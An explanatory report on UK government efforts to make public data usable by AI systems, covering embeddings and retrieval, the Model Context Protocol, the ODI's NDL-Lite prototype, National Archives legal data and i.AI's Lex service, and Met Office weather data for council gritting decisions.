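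Departments also hold large amounts of text, including laws, letters and guidance. A search for exact words can miss the right passage. For example, someone who types "money for my kids" may not find a page about Child Benefit.

Embeddings let software search documents by meaning. The software first cuts each document into "chunks", which might be a paragraph or two long. An AI model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures something of its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

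Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two shows how the comparison works. Suppose "money for my kids" becomes (0.9, 0.1), a passage on claiming Child Benefit becomes (0.8, 0.2) and one on fishing licences becomes (0.1, 0.9). Each pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the same starting point. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

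- Child Benefit: (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.906 × 0.825) ≈ 0.99
- Fishing licences: (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.906 × 0.906) ≈ 0.22

The numbers after each division sign are the lengths of the two arrows. The Child Benefit passage is a much closer match, even though it shares no important words with the search.

A vector database stores the embeddings and quickly finds the closest ones to a given one. GOV.UK developers used one in *govuk-topic-taxonomy-static-suggestions-experiment*, a trial of automatic topic tags. For each page, their program found the five most similar pages and suggested the tags those pages had.

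Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines this kind of search with a language model:

1. The system turns the user's question into an embedding.
2. The database returns the chunks with the most similar embeddings.
3. The system gives the model the question together with those chunks.
4. The model writes an answer based on the retrieved text.

DWP used RAG for DWP ASK, an internal chatbot that answers questions about policy. DWP can update the chatbot's knowledge by changing the documents, and the model does not have to recall the policy from its training. That is a big advantage, because the models in the ODI's earlier experiment rarely recalled official statistics. The Open Source Initiative's *Governments as data providers for AI* reports that the models could not reliably recall the data even when newspapers had also published it.

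RAG can still give wrong answers. If the database contains last year's rules, the model may present them as current. The AI company Faculty raised this problem with DSIT after working on the Department for Education's store of curriculum material. When the department changes a policy, the store has to change too. Chunking can also separate a rule from an exception two paragraphs later.

DSIT wanted publishers to supply embeddings along with their text. This would save developers some work, but embeddings from different models generally can't be compared, so users would have to search with the same model as the publisher. The publisher would also have to redo every embedding if it changed models.

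### The Model Context Protocol

An AI system needs to send a query to get a figure from a live database. It could use an ordinary API, but each API has its own rules, so a developer usually has to write code for each one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI systems a common way to connect to many databases and tools.

The data holder runs an MCP server, and the AI application contains an MCP client. A typical exchange goes like this:

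1. The client connects and asks what the server offers.
2. The server sends a list of tools, with a description of each one and the inputs it needs. One tool might look up recorded crimes by area and year.
3. The AI model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool.
4. The client sends the tool's name and the inputs, such as "Leeds" and "2025".
5. The server runs the query and sends back the result, which the model uses in its answer.

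Once a department has built an MCP server, any AI application that supports the protocol can use it if the department allows access. According to the Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026), a trial on legal texts gave early evidence that MCP significantly improves AI output.

MCP does not improve the underlying data. If a database contains an unexplained 9999, the server will send it to the model like any other number. The department can explain the code in the tool's description or alongside the result, but only if someone knows what it means.

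### The action plan and the checklist

The guidelines include an "action plan", which is mostly a list of obstacles with suggestions for dealing with them. It has no deadlines, budget or list of who should do what. DSIT based the plan on seven interviews with public bodies and a review of 12 organisations.

Some obstacles come from old technology. The NHS reported more than 50 systems for managing contacts with the public and other users, and 190 services for authorising access. The environment department, Defra, still had more than 500 services that used paper forms.

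i.AI told DSIT that public bodies interpret data protection law differently, which it saw as a major barrier. According to esynergy, officials tend to refuse requests when senior leaders have not said how much risk they will accept. DSIT suggested that leaders publish statements of how much risk they will accept and that departments settle the legal questions separately for each dataset.

The checklist has 24 statements, which an AI development team can use to assess a dataset:

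| Topic | Statements | What the team should know or have, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 4 | Whether the AI's output will affect individuals |
| Law and governance | 4 | Whether it may use the data to train a model |
| Metadata | 6 | What each table and field means |
| Text, images and audio | 5 | A way to trace each chunk or embedding to its source file |
| Long-term operation | 5 | A way to reconstruct the training data exactly |

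A team that worked through the metadata statements properly would find the problem with "val". But the checklist has no pass mark, and nobody outside the team has to check the answers. DSIT said organisations could score datasets on a four-point scale but did not define the points. It also warned that no universal checklist could determine whether a dataset was ready.

AI will probably take over some of the preparation. i.AI told DSIT that AI tools often convert old material into structured data. That makes the advice on file formats less important, but a model can't determine from a file alone whether a department may lawfully reuse it.

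The guidelines needed more checking. In the web version, the footnote on embeddings links to a news article about council tax valuations, and one table gives the second pillar the name of the first. Several links in DSIT's PDF version contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, which suggests someone used ChatGPT to find sources.

### The NDL-Lite test

In March 2026, two months after the guidelines came out, the Open Data Institute (ODI) released a prototype of the library called NDL-Lite. The ODI's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* explains that the institute wanted to turn an abstract policy into something people could use and improve.

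The Open Data Institute (ODI) collected open data from six government sources, including data.gov.uk and the Office for National Statistics. Sim reports in *UK's National Data Library Faces Data Quality Challenges in Early Trial* that the work took four months. The ODI's *NDL Core Data Pipeline* describes how software gathered the data, cleaned it, put it into consistent formats and generated embeddings for search. The ODI then published the data and the code.

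In *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, Elena Simperl, the ODI's director of research, says the result was 38 gigabytes of data from more than 100,000 files. Press reports described the files as datasets, but one dataset can contain several files, so there may be fewer datasets than files.

The ODI then tested the collection with AI agents. One agent combined official data on electric vehicle charging points with transcripts of parliamentary debates. In under a minute, it produced a short report on business opportunities in rural charging. Simperl did not say whether anyone had checked the report's accuracy.

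According to *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI* (Horton, 2026), a search for crime statistics returned datasets that looked relevant, but many were separate releases from local authorities. These could not be combined because they followed no shared standard. One important Home Office dataset had not been updated since 2018. A newer version existed, but the ODI could not get it through the ONS's API. These problems made it hard to follow recorded crimes through to charges and convictions.

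When official data was hard to reach or interpret, the AI systems used news articles and commercial databases instead. Simperl argued that this defeats the purpose of publishing authoritative data.

Data from the ONS worked much better, even though it also lacked attached metadata. It had clear titles, consistent formats and up-to-date economic statistics. This suggests that departments could make their data much more useful with clear titles and regular updates, before they attempt everything in the guidelines.

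Simperl described vague titles, missing metadata, inconsistent date formats and old data, but gave no figures for how common these faults are or how often agents abandoned official sources. The crime example shows that the problem can affect an important subject, but not what share of the 100,000 files have it. The government's estimate of broken links on the old data.gov.uk is a better source for a figure on faults.

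The ODI also had an interest in the result, since it had long argued that the government should repair its data first. Others can check the result by repeating the tests with the published data and code.

The ODI concluded that a first version of the library need not be expensive, because its team built the prototype with limited resources and a lot of open-source software. But the prototype used only open data, so the team did not have to handle personal records or persuade departments to share them, which may be the more expensive part.

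#### The government's response

The government does not appear to have answered the ODI's findings directly. The closest response is a written parliamentary answer of 19 October 2026, in which DCMS minister Stephanie Peacock wrote that "significant work" had gone into improving the website's listings and keeping their links and information current. She was replying to a question from Ben Spencer MP about access to datasets and did not mention NDL-Lite.

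Better listings would help with some of the problems the ODI found, such as misleading titles, but they would not make crime figures from different councils comparable.

Simperl wrote that the website's team was working hard to make up for past underinvestment by cleaning and grouping data and preparing a manual for publishers. The National Data Library website now has a data manual with a section on AI.

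### Whether anyone has to follow the guidelines

The guidelines are not binding, though some of the advice restates duties that departments already have under data protection law. DSIT described the guidelines as "initial", asked for comments and set no deadline for departments to adopt them.

The clearest evidence that the guidelines are being used comes from The National Archives. In June 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) wrote that the next phase of its legal data work with The National Archives would build on them. But The National Archives had contributed to the guidelines, and GDS had already judged its legal data close to AI-ready. A department using the guidelines to improve poor data would be a better test, but no department appears to have published such a case or a completed checklist.

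In June, GDS also announced a revised "data maturity" service, which will help departments judge the quality and management of their data before they start AI projects, according to Think Digital Partners' *GDS and National Archives pilot highlights importance of data maturity* (2026).

In November, the consultancy Carruthers and Jackson announced that the government had adopted the firm's data maturity framework (Business Quarter, *Government adopts common data maturity framework*, 2026). The framework covers an organisation's purpose, people, methods and tools. A department could do well in all four areas and still publish a table containing unexplained values, such as 9999.

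## Legal data from the National Archives for small businesses

DSIT justified the legal guidance project by saying that smaller businesses lose £13.6 billion a year by failing to deal with legal issues, such as contracts and disputes. It hoped that AI systems could use The National Archives' legal data to give these businesses cheaper help. In its press release, the UK government said users might include cafés and shops that need help with, for example, employment contracts or buying from abroad.

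The government did not promise a public advice service. It committed itself only to finding out what could be done with the data.

### Where the £13.6 billion comes from

DSIT gave no source for the figure. It matches one in LondonLovesBusiness' *YouGov Survey shows UK SMEs encounter eight legal issues a year* (2017), a news report on a survey commissioned by LawBite, which sells legal services online. The Centre for Economics and Business Research, a consultancy, analysed the results at the end of 2016, so the estimate was about nine years old when DSIT used it.

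Crunch's *Failing to take care of legal issues costing UK SMEs £13.6 billion*, an article by a LawBite manager, reports that YouGov asked businesses how much they had lost through a range of legal problems, including tax, software, suppliers and staff. The total is therefore based on what owners believed they had lost. Start Up Loans' *Could better legal cover save your business money?* describes it as an "upper estimate", but neither article gives a lower one.

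The published averages are hard to reconcile with the total. Businesses with fewer than ten employees reported about three legal problems a year, at an average cost of £2,240 each:

3 × £2,240 = £6,720 a year

The UK had roughly five million small and medium-sized businesses, most with fewer than ten employees. If all of them lost £6,720 each, the total would be more than £33 billion. But LawBite's figure for businesses with fewer than ten employees was just over £7 billion, enough for only about a million businesses to have lost that amount. Cebr may have left out people who work alone, but the articles do not explain how Cebr scaled up the survey.

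The average loss in the food and beverage sector was £36,011 a year. Few cafés could lose that much every year and stay open, so a small number of very large losses probably raised the average.

Other surveys have produced very different totals. The Legal Services Board's *The legal needs of small businesses* estimates that legal problems cost small businesses £40 billion in 2017. The board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, had earlier estimated £100 billion a year, according to Legal Futures' *Massive unmet legal need among small businesses, landmark research finds*. The totals depend heavily on what counts as a legal problem. LawBite's survey found that the average business had more than eight a year. The board's *New research reveals the legal struggles facing small businesses* reports that in a later survey of over 10,000 small businesses, only 32% had any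 in a year.

The board's later survey is better evidence for the project than the £13.6 billion figure. Only a quarter of small businesses used professional help with their legal issues, while around half dealt with them alone or did nothing. Cheap, reliable information could help many of them, but it would not save the full cost of their legal problems, because a business can know exactly what a customer owes and still not get paid.

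### What The National Archives holds

The National Archives runs two legal collections. One contains legislation, meaning Acts of Parliament and the more detailed "secondary" rules that ministers make under them. The other contains court judgments, which show how judges have interpreted those laws and decided disputes.

| | Legislation | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Website | legislation.gov.uk | Find Case Law |
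| Area | The whole UK | Mainly England and Wales |
| Formats | XML, web pages, PDF and update feeds | XML and web pages |
| Main gap | Amended versions of much older secondary legislation | Most decisions of the lower courts |
| Standard licence | Open Government Licence | Open Justice Licence |
| Training an AI model | Allowed under the standard licence | Needs a separate licence |

XML is a text format with labels that software can read. The labels mark where each section and paragraph of an Act begins, so a program can request section 86 without downloading the other few hundred sections.

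#### Legislation and its amendments

The oldest English Act in the collection dates from 1267. The National Data Library's *Legislation* page describes the data as complete from 1988 for Acts and other primary legislation, and from 2014 for secondary legislation. But the National Archives holds all secondary legislation from 1987, according to legislation.gov.uk's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The year 2014 matters because UK, Scottish and Welsh secondary legislation made since then is available in "revised" form, with later changes written into the text.

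Revision is essential because Parliament often changes a law by passing another one. A new Act might replace the words "one week" in an old Act with "two weeks", and anyone who read only the old Act as first published would get the period wrong. Editors at The National Archives aim to update the online text within three months of a change taking effect, and usually do so much sooner.

In the meantime, the website shows a warning that lists changes the editors have not yet made. Legislation.gov.uk's *Limitations* explains that the XML also has a labelled field for these "unapplied effects", so a developer could program an AI system to check that field before every answer.

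The warning can also be late, because the editors typically need four to eight weeks to add the effects of new legislation to the lists. Most laws give more notice than that, but if a change takes effect at once, both the text and the warning may be out of date for several weeks.

#### Judgments and their gaps

Find Case Law regularly publishes judgments from the higher courts, including the Supreme Court from 2009, the civil division of the Court of Appeal from 2001 and most of the High Court from 2003. It also publishes decisions of the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which are useful to employers. The National Archives' *Courts and coverage* lists what is missing, including all decisions of Scottish and Northern Irish courts and most decisions of the county courts, where many small businesses would go to recover an unpaid bill. The shortage of county court decisions makes it harder to judge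 how a typical dispute ends, but it matters less for finding out what the law is, because higher courts set the precedents.

A more serious problem is that the collection may contain a judgment but not the later one that overturned it. The National Archives tells readers to check for this themselves. Other judgments are missing because some judges did not send them in, according to a review of the service's first year, to April 2023, by the ICLR, a publisher of law reports. The Law Gazette reported that the ICLR called this problem "systemic", though only 3% of judgments from the Court of Appeal's civil division were unpublished. These figures are old, and the service has grown since.

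#### The extra licence for judgments

The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0* lets anyone copy judgments and use them in commercial products. It excludes "computational analysis", which covers searching the collection in bulk with software, extracting data from large numbers of judgments and training AI models on them. The National Archives' *When you need permission* explains that people can still search for cases and download judgments one at a time as they need them.

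This leaves some doubt about AI assistants. A developer who turns the whole collection into embeddings, so that an assistant can search it by meaning, is almost certainly doing computational analysis, but an assistant that looks up a single judgment to answer one question does much the same thing as a human reader. The National Archives advises anyone who is unsure to ask.

Applying for the extra licence is free, but the form has 29 questions and applicants can't save it partway through. They must accept nine principles that the Ministry of Justice set in 2023, on matters such as privacy, bias and respect for the courts, and explain the risks they see under each. The National Archives' *What you need to apply for a licence* includes a question on whether the applicant intends to "produce fully automated legal advice", which is close to what the government hoped AI systems would give small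 businesses. The National Archives does not say whether answering yes leads to a refusal.

Caution is justified because judgments contain details of people's health, families and finances, and software could combine several of them to identify someone whose name the court had withheld. For this reason, The National Archives and the Ministry of Justice keep the text of judgments out of search engines, which also makes an AI system that relies on ordinary web searches less likely to find the official version of a case.

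Courts sometimes withdraw or correct a judgment, and users of the data have to update their copies. In a system that retrieves documents, the developer can delete the old version. Removing a judgment from a model already trained on it is much harder.

### What the discovery found

The Government Digital Service (GDS) and The National Archives finished their discovery in April 2026. They wanted to learn whether legislation and case law could be made more suitable for AI, and whether people could rely on AI "when it matters most to citizens and businesses". GDS published three findings in June.

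GDS judged the legal data to be close to AI-ready, and credited The National Archives' staff and leadership as well as the quality of the data. That assessment is believable for legislation, which has labelled text, a permissive licence and editors who keep it current. It is less clear for judgments, because developers still need special permission to use them in bulk, and legal status is part of AI-readiness under DSIT's own guidelines. GDS did not give separate assessments of the two collections.

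GDS called the discovery "a pilot that can be replicated". But The National Archives has been publishing structured legal data for years, so a department with poor data would have far more to do to replicate the pilot.

GDS also found that the technology was changing too quickly for the government to invest heavily in one tool. It wrote that if the team had gone straight to building a legal chatbot, it might have been working on the same problem as the world's largest AI companies "with a fraction of the budget". This seems right, because general AI models have improved so fast that a chatbot designed around the weaknesses of a 2025 model might have been obsolete before it launched.

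The remaining finding, which GDS considered the most important, was that the government could add most by working out how to check AI answers. Companies already have strong reasons to build legal AI tools, but a small business has no easy way to tell which are accurate. The government is well placed to help because it employs many lawyers and drafts much of the law. It could, for example, write several hundred realistic questions, have lawyers agree on the answers and publish each tool's score. GDS has not said whether it plans anything like this.

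### The hackathon

As part of the discovery, GDS and The National Archives ran a hackathon, which the Department for Business and Trade and the Ministry of Justice helped to organise. Forty lawyers, policymakers, data scientists and engineers from universities, the civil service and smaller companies tested ways of giving AI systems access to legal data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

This trial gave GDS its early evidence that MCP makes "a significant positive difference" to the quality of AI output. Think Digital Partners added that the comparison was with models relying only on their training data, which GDS did not mention in its own account.

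GDS does not appear to have published any measurements from the event. It has not said which models the participants used, what they asked, who judged the answers or how many were wrong. MCP quite likely helped, since a model that can read the current law has an obvious advantage over one relying on its training data. Without measurements, nobody outside the project can tell whether MCP removed most of the errors or only a few.

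By 2026, the popular AI assistants could search the web, so a small business owner would rarely rely on a model's memory alone. A more useful test would compare MCP with ordinary web search, which can already find legislation.gov.uk and official guidance.

### The alpha phase

In June, GDS wrote that the partnership was moving into its alpha phase. The team would look further at MCP and study how managing data well reduces the risks of opening it to AI systems. GDS gave no end date and did not say which prototypes it would build. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published any results from this phase.

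### Lex

Lex, an experimental service from the government's AI incubator, i.AI, already provides the kind of connection tested at the hackathon. It gives AI systems access to UK legislation through MCP or an ordinary API, and users can connect it to assistants such as Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft's Copilot Studio. GDS has not said whether hackathon participants used it.

Lex takes its data from legislation.gov.uk and can search by meaning or for exact words. It holds Acts, secondary legislation, explanatory notes and records of amendments. Its collection starts in 1267 and is complete from 1963. It does not include court judgments, so it cannot find the cases in which judges have interpreted a law.

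Some older laws exist only as scanned PDFs, and i.AI used a language model to turn them into text. Nobody has independently checked these transcriptions. Lex labels them so that users know to compare them with the original when accuracy is critical, since users could otherwise mistake an error, such as a wrong number, for the actual wording of an old Act.

i.AI offers Lex for research and warns developers against relying on it in a finished product. It limits each internet address to 60 requests a minute and 1,000 an hour. If an assistant needed five requests to answer a question, a company using one address could answer only 200 questions an hour. That is plenty for a trial but too little for a popular service. However, i.AI has released the code under a licence that lets companies run their own copies, and it provides the data for download every week.

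i.AI also supplies a set of research instructions for Claude, known as a "skill", to use alongside the search tools. The two do different jobs. The tools find the text of a law, while the instructions guide the model in how to research a legal question.

### How often AI gets the law wrong

Better evidence comes from the United States, though none of it concerns Lex or UK small businesses. In 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale published a test that used about 200 questions on US law. GPT-4, which had no documents to consult, gave false or wrongly sourced answers 43% of the time. The rate was 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, two commercial tools that retrieved legal documents.

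The researchers ran these tests in 2024, and AI models are much better now, so the rates are no guide to current tools. The kinds of mistake are still relevant. Sometimes a tool retrieved a document that looked relevant but came from the wrong place or was no longer good law, and sometimes it found the right case but misread it. Better models should misread fewer cases, but even an excellent model can't correct for a missing appeal judgment or an amendment that nobody has entered.

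In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three specialist legal products with human lawyers on US legal research questions. The AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT, which could search the web, did about as well as the specialist products. This supports GDS's decision not to build its own chatbot. It also suggests that a special connection to legal data may help less than a comparison with an unaided model would imply.

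A fair assessment of a legal tool would compare it with what small businesses do now. About three-quarters get no professional help, so a tool that is right most of the time could leave many of them better off. It could also make things worse for an owner who would otherwise have phoned a free helpline or noticed that the question was difficult.

### A café owner asks about notice

Suppose the owner of a café in Leeds has to dismiss a waiter who has worked there for five years, and asks an AI system how much notice to give. The legal minimum is five weeks. The system needs several pieces of information to reach that answer and know whether it applies.

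| What the system needs | In this case | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The current law | One week for each full year, between 2 and 12 years of service | It retrieves an old version |
| The part of the UK | England, where this law applies | It gives the same source to a café in Belfast |
| Amendments in force | No change to the five-week rule on the day of dismissal | It misses a new change, or applies one that has not started |
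| The contract | Perhaps a longer notice period | It never sees the contract |
| The employee's history | Five full years as an employee | The owner gives the wrong start date |

The rule is in section 86 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which legislation.gov.uk marks as applying to England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has separate employment legislation. A single section can also have different wording in different parts of the UK. Legislation.gov.uk's *data reuse documentation* calls these "concurrent versions", and a system that retrieves the first one it finds may pick the wrong one.

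Checking the date is just as important. In June 2026, legislation.gov.uk listed the *Employment Rights Act 1996* as up to date with all known changes in force by 6 June, with a warning that further changes might take effect later. A system could easily find a news article about a future change and present that change as the current rule. It should compare the date the change takes effect with the date of the dismissal.

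The waiter's contract can also give more notice than the legal minimum, but not less, according to GOV.UK's *Redundancy* guidance. If the contract specifies two months, the correct answer is two months, even if the system has retrieved the right section of the Act. No public database contains the contract, so the system has to prompt the user for it.

If the contract does not mention notice, five weeks may still be too short. Irwin Mitchell's *Myth busting employees entitlement to notice* explains that a court or tribunal will look at what the employer and employee intended, rather than simply assume the legal minimum. To advise on that, a system would need judgments from similar disputes, which Lex does not have.

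The waiter's history can also change the answer. Someone who has worked for four years and eleven months is entitled to four weeks, because only full years count. If the owner bought the café two years ago, the waiter's service under the previous owner will normally count too. *Dismissal or redundancy*, by Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, says that casual workers, agency workers and people on zero-hours contracts are unlikely to legally be employees.

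A current AI model would probably answer "five weeks" correctly without looking anything up, because Acas, GOV.UK and many law firms have published the rule. Access to legislation is more useful for obscure or recently changed rules. In this example, the system is more likely to fail by asking the owner too few questions. The owner may also have asked the wrong question, since giving the correct notice does not make a dismissal fair, and an unfair dismissal claim could cost the café far more than a week's wages.

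### Who pays for a wrong answer

If the owner follows bad advice and gives four weeks' notice, the waiter can claim the missing week's pay of £450 from the café. The employer owes the money whether the advice came from a chatbot, a website or a friend.

The owner might try to recover the loss from the company that provided the AI system. The result would depend on their contract, and AI companies' terms commonly limit their liability and tell users not to treat answers as professional advice. Courts can disregard unreasonable limits, but hardly anyone would go to court over £450.

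Claiming against The National Archives would be harder still. It supplies judgments "as is" under the Open Justice Licence and accepts no liability for errors, omissions or any loss they cause. The Open Government Licence, which covers legislation, has a similar exclusion. Without such terms, a public body might hesitate to release data for free, since it can't control what other people's software does with it.

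A government chatbot would raise a different problem, because the answers would come from the government. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, although the airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers. The decision does not bind UK courts, but it shows why a public body would want to test a legal chatbot thoroughly before releasing it as a government service.

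Businesses have more protection when a regulated law firm is accountable for the AI's work. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to help smaller businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Named solicitors are responsible for its work, and it must carry insurance. Garfield handles one common type of dispute, so its work is easier to check than answers to any question a café owner might ask.

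### Whether small businesses can use it yet

As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have launched a legal advice service from this project, and GDS's findings suggest that it may never build one. Find Case Law does not give legal advice either, according to The National Archives' *About Find Case Law*. Small business owners can read free guidance from Acas and GOV.UK, or ask a commercial AI assistant. Those with some technical skill can connect that assistant to Lex, but Lex is an experiment.

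## Met Office weather data for businesses and councils

Like the legal project, the weather project began with data already in good condition. The Met Office publishes much of what it produces, but using the raw data takes specialist skills. DSIT wanted to explore where the data, together with AI tools and "compute allocation" (a share of time on a supercomputer), could help a wider range of organisations. The UK government's press release described a narrower task, in which researchers would test converting the data into formats that suit AI tools and other technology.

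DSIT justified the project by saying that more than 1 in 5 British businesses lost money because of storms and severe weather in 2024. It did not name a source, so readers can't check which businesses answered or how much they lost. The figure also doesn't measure how much better weather data would help. A flooded pub would lose money even with a perfect forecast, although a warning might give staff time to move stock upstairs.

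DSIT gave two examples of possible users: a council that grits only the roads that need it, and a café deciding whether to stock hot chocolate or ice cream. The café example is weak, because the owner can already check the forecast on a phone. Comparing past sales with past weather might be more useful, but that would require the café's own sales records.

### Forecasts, observations and climate records

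A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates the weather in each part. The Met Office's main UK forecast uses squares 2 km across, and its global forecast uses 10 km squares. The difference in size matters in hilly areas, where a valley floor can freeze while the slopes above it stay a degree or two warmer.

Both forecasts are deterministic, meaning they give a single value for each place and time, such as −0.5°C at 5am. They do not show how likely other temperatures are. Forecasters estimate that by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If 6 runs out of 20 produce a frost, the chance of frost is roughly 30%.

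Observations are measurements of weather that has already happened, taken by weather stations, instruments at sea and rainfall radar. Some datasets turn scattered measurements into a complete grid, such as HadUK-Grid, which covers the UK's past climate. CEDA's *Improved local UK weather data freely available* (2025) announced a prototype called Crowd-Grid, which adds readings from members of the public to give more local detail on daily high and low temperatures. Its grid squares are 1 km across, and it is meant to better reflect the temperatures people experience in built-up areas.

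The Met Office also publishes climate projections for the decades ahead. They can help a council with long-term decisions, such as whether a new school needs more shade, but not with daily ones, such as whether to grit the roads.

### What is free and what is sold

Much of the data was free without the project. This table combines information from the Met Office and the NERC Environmental Data Service, a publicly funded group of data centres that includes CEDA.

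| Data | Cost or terms | Where users get it |
|---|---|---|
| UK and global forecasts on a grid | Open access | Microsoft's Planetary Computer, an online platform for environmental data |
| Hourly observations from UK land stations | No licence fee, but annual charges that depend on the bulletins required | The Met Office |
| Past observations (MIDAS Open) and HadUK-Grid | Open access | CEDA |
| Selected climate data and projections | Publicly available | The Met Office's Climate Data Portal |
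| Datasets made for a particular business | Sold commercially | The Met Office |

Users can face charges for hourly observations even though the data is called "free". The Met Office says users have to take complete bulletins, so a council can't order readings from just one nearby station. The Met Office's Weather DataHub API is more flexible because users can select the region, time step and measurements they need.

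*Weather data for business* describes a commercial Met Office service that turns public weather data into datasets for particular business purposes. If the project gave small businesses something similar for free, the Met Office might lose some paying customers. The government has not said what the free service would include, and Murray acknowledged that it had no general rule for deciding which public data to charge for.

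The Met Office's *From data to decisions*, an account of a panel discussion, quotes Fawad Qureshi of the data company Snowflake as saying that the Met Office returns £19 to society for every £1 of taxpayers' money. Supporters of free data can cite this figure as evidence of wider benefits, but it is an average for all the Met Office's work, most of which the public already benefits from. The return on making one more dataset free could be much higher or lower.

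### Why forecast files are hard to use

Forecast data has more dimensions than a spreadsheet's rows and columns. Each temperature belongs to a latitude, a longitude, a height, the time it applies to and the time the model run began. Meteorologists store such data in specialist formats like NetCDF and GRIB, which ordinary office software can't open. MIDAS Open is much easier to use because it comes as CSV files that work in Excel. The NERC Environmental Data Service gives this as a reason for its popularity.

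The forecasts are also very large. Microsoft's platform holds a two-year archive of more than 600 terabytes of past forecasts, or roughly 800 gigabytes a day. An office with a 100-megabit internet connection would need about 18 months to download it all.

The Met Office's release on the Planetary Computer deals with some of these problems. Users can search the forecasts by time and region through a catalogue that follows a common standard, STAC, and analyse them on the platform without downloading them. The Met Office is also publishing example notebooks that combine explanations with working code. These help programmers, but probably not the person who runs a council's gritting service.

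Users also have to know which data to request, because the Met Office divides each of the two forecasts into four collections, covering conditions near the surface, at set heights, at set air pressures and through the whole atmosphere. Forecast files often give temperatures in kelvin, a scale on which water freezes at 273.15. An AI system that mistook those figures for degrees Celsius would overestimate every temperature by about 273 degrees.

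Current AI agents can write the code to open these files and extract the forecast for one town, so converting the formats is probably less valuable than it seemed when DSIT designed the project. Choosing the right measurement is harder. Forecasts usually give the air temperature at about head height, but ice forms on the road surface, which can be several degrees colder on a clear night. Councils therefore commonly buy specialist forecasts of road temperatures, and the project would need to improve on those, not just on the public forecast.

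### When better data changes a gritting decision

Economists and forecasters have a standard rule for decisions of this kind. Let *C* be the cost of gritting a route, *L* the loss that gritting would avoid if ice formed, and *p* the probability of ice. If the council does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. Gritting is worthwhile when that is more than the cost:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

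Suppose it costs £10,000 to grit a route for one night and ice would cause £50,000 of damage and disruption. These figures are invented. The threshold is:

£10,000 ÷ £50,000 = 0.2, or 20%

The council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 20%, even though most nights just above that threshold will be free of ice.

Suppose the council has two such routes, one over a hill and one through a town. With only a general forecast for the district, it has to assume the same chance of ice on both. Better local data gives it a separate figure for each.

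| Chance of ice in the district | Hill route | Town route | Decision without local data | Decision with local data | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 10% | Grit both | Grit the hill only | £5,000 |
| 30% | 35% | 25% | Grit both | Grit both | £0 |
| 15% | 25% | 5% | Grit neither | Grit the hill only | £2,500 |

On the first night, the council would have spent £20,000 gritting both routes. With local data, it spends £10,000 on the hill and accepts an expected loss of £5,000 in the town, for a total of £15,000. On the second night, the local data is just as accurate, but both routes are still above 20%, so the council saves nothing. On the third night, the council grits a road it would have left untreated without the local data.

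Local data is therefore most useful on nights when the temperature is close to freezing, and in places where conditions vary a lot over a short distance. It makes no difference when the whole district is certain to freeze or certain to stay above freezing.

The threshold also depends on how the council values accidents. If ice on a busy road could cause £500,000 of harm, the threshold falls to 2%, and the council should grit on almost any night when ice is possible. Local data would then rarely change the decision, because it would have to show that ice was very unlikely. Councils in England and Wales also have a legal duty to keep ice from endangering people on their roads, as far as is reasonably practicable, so they can't decide on cost alone.

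#### Getting from a temperature to a probability

The rule needs a probability, but the forecasts on Microsoft's platform give a single temperature. A developer could use the archive to estimate the probability. Suppose the forecast low for the hill was between −1°C and 0°C on 40 past nights, and ice formed on 12 of them. The next time the forecast is in that range, the chance of ice is about 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. But a two-year archive covers only about two winters, so it includes few cold nights, and the council would need its own records of when each road froze.

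The Met Office warns that people who repackage forecasts also need to communicate the probabilities. A tool that showed only "ice" or "no ice" would be easy to read, but a council could not use it to apply a threshold such as a 20% chance of ice.

AI may be able to supply the local detail. At the Met Office's panel discussion, Niall Robinson of the chip company NVIDIA described using AI to turn a broad forecast into one for a single site, such as a solar farm. The same approach could work for a stretch of road. A council could test it fairly cheaply by counting how many of last winter's gritting decisions the new forecasts would have changed and checking which changes would have been right.

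### The Cambridge supercomputer

On the same day as it announced the test projects, the government promised a further £16 million for the AI Research Resource at the University of Cambridge. This national service gives researchers and smaller companies free time on supercomputers. Varsity reports in *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer* that UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, provided another £20 million. The UK government promised in *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) that the combined £36 million would increase the service's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026.

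The university got its new machine, Zenith, but users got access later than promised. AMD (2026), which made the chips, described Zenith as a recent addition on 10 June, the day the university launched it. According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, the new hardware entered "Early Access service" in August.

The sixfold increase is harder to confirm. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* reports the companies' statement that Zenith's processors deliver six times the performance of Dawn, the older Cambridge machine, but according to BeBeez (2026), the builders had not revealed Zenith's precise specifications when it launched. Accounts also differ on what happened to Dawn. Cambridge University Hospitals describes Zenith as Dawn's replacement, while the University of Cambridge lists both machines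 as part of the national service.

The expansion is part of a government commitment, reported by Salmon (2026) in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, to make the service twenty times its 2025 size by 2030.

Few of the organisations DSIT had in mind need a supercomputer, and the gritting calculation can be done in a spreadsheet. The national supercomputing service is for researchers and small or medium-sized businesses. A company training a model to predict ice on individual roads could apply through a route for businesses whose AI products are not yet on the market. A council would probably have to work with such a company or a university.

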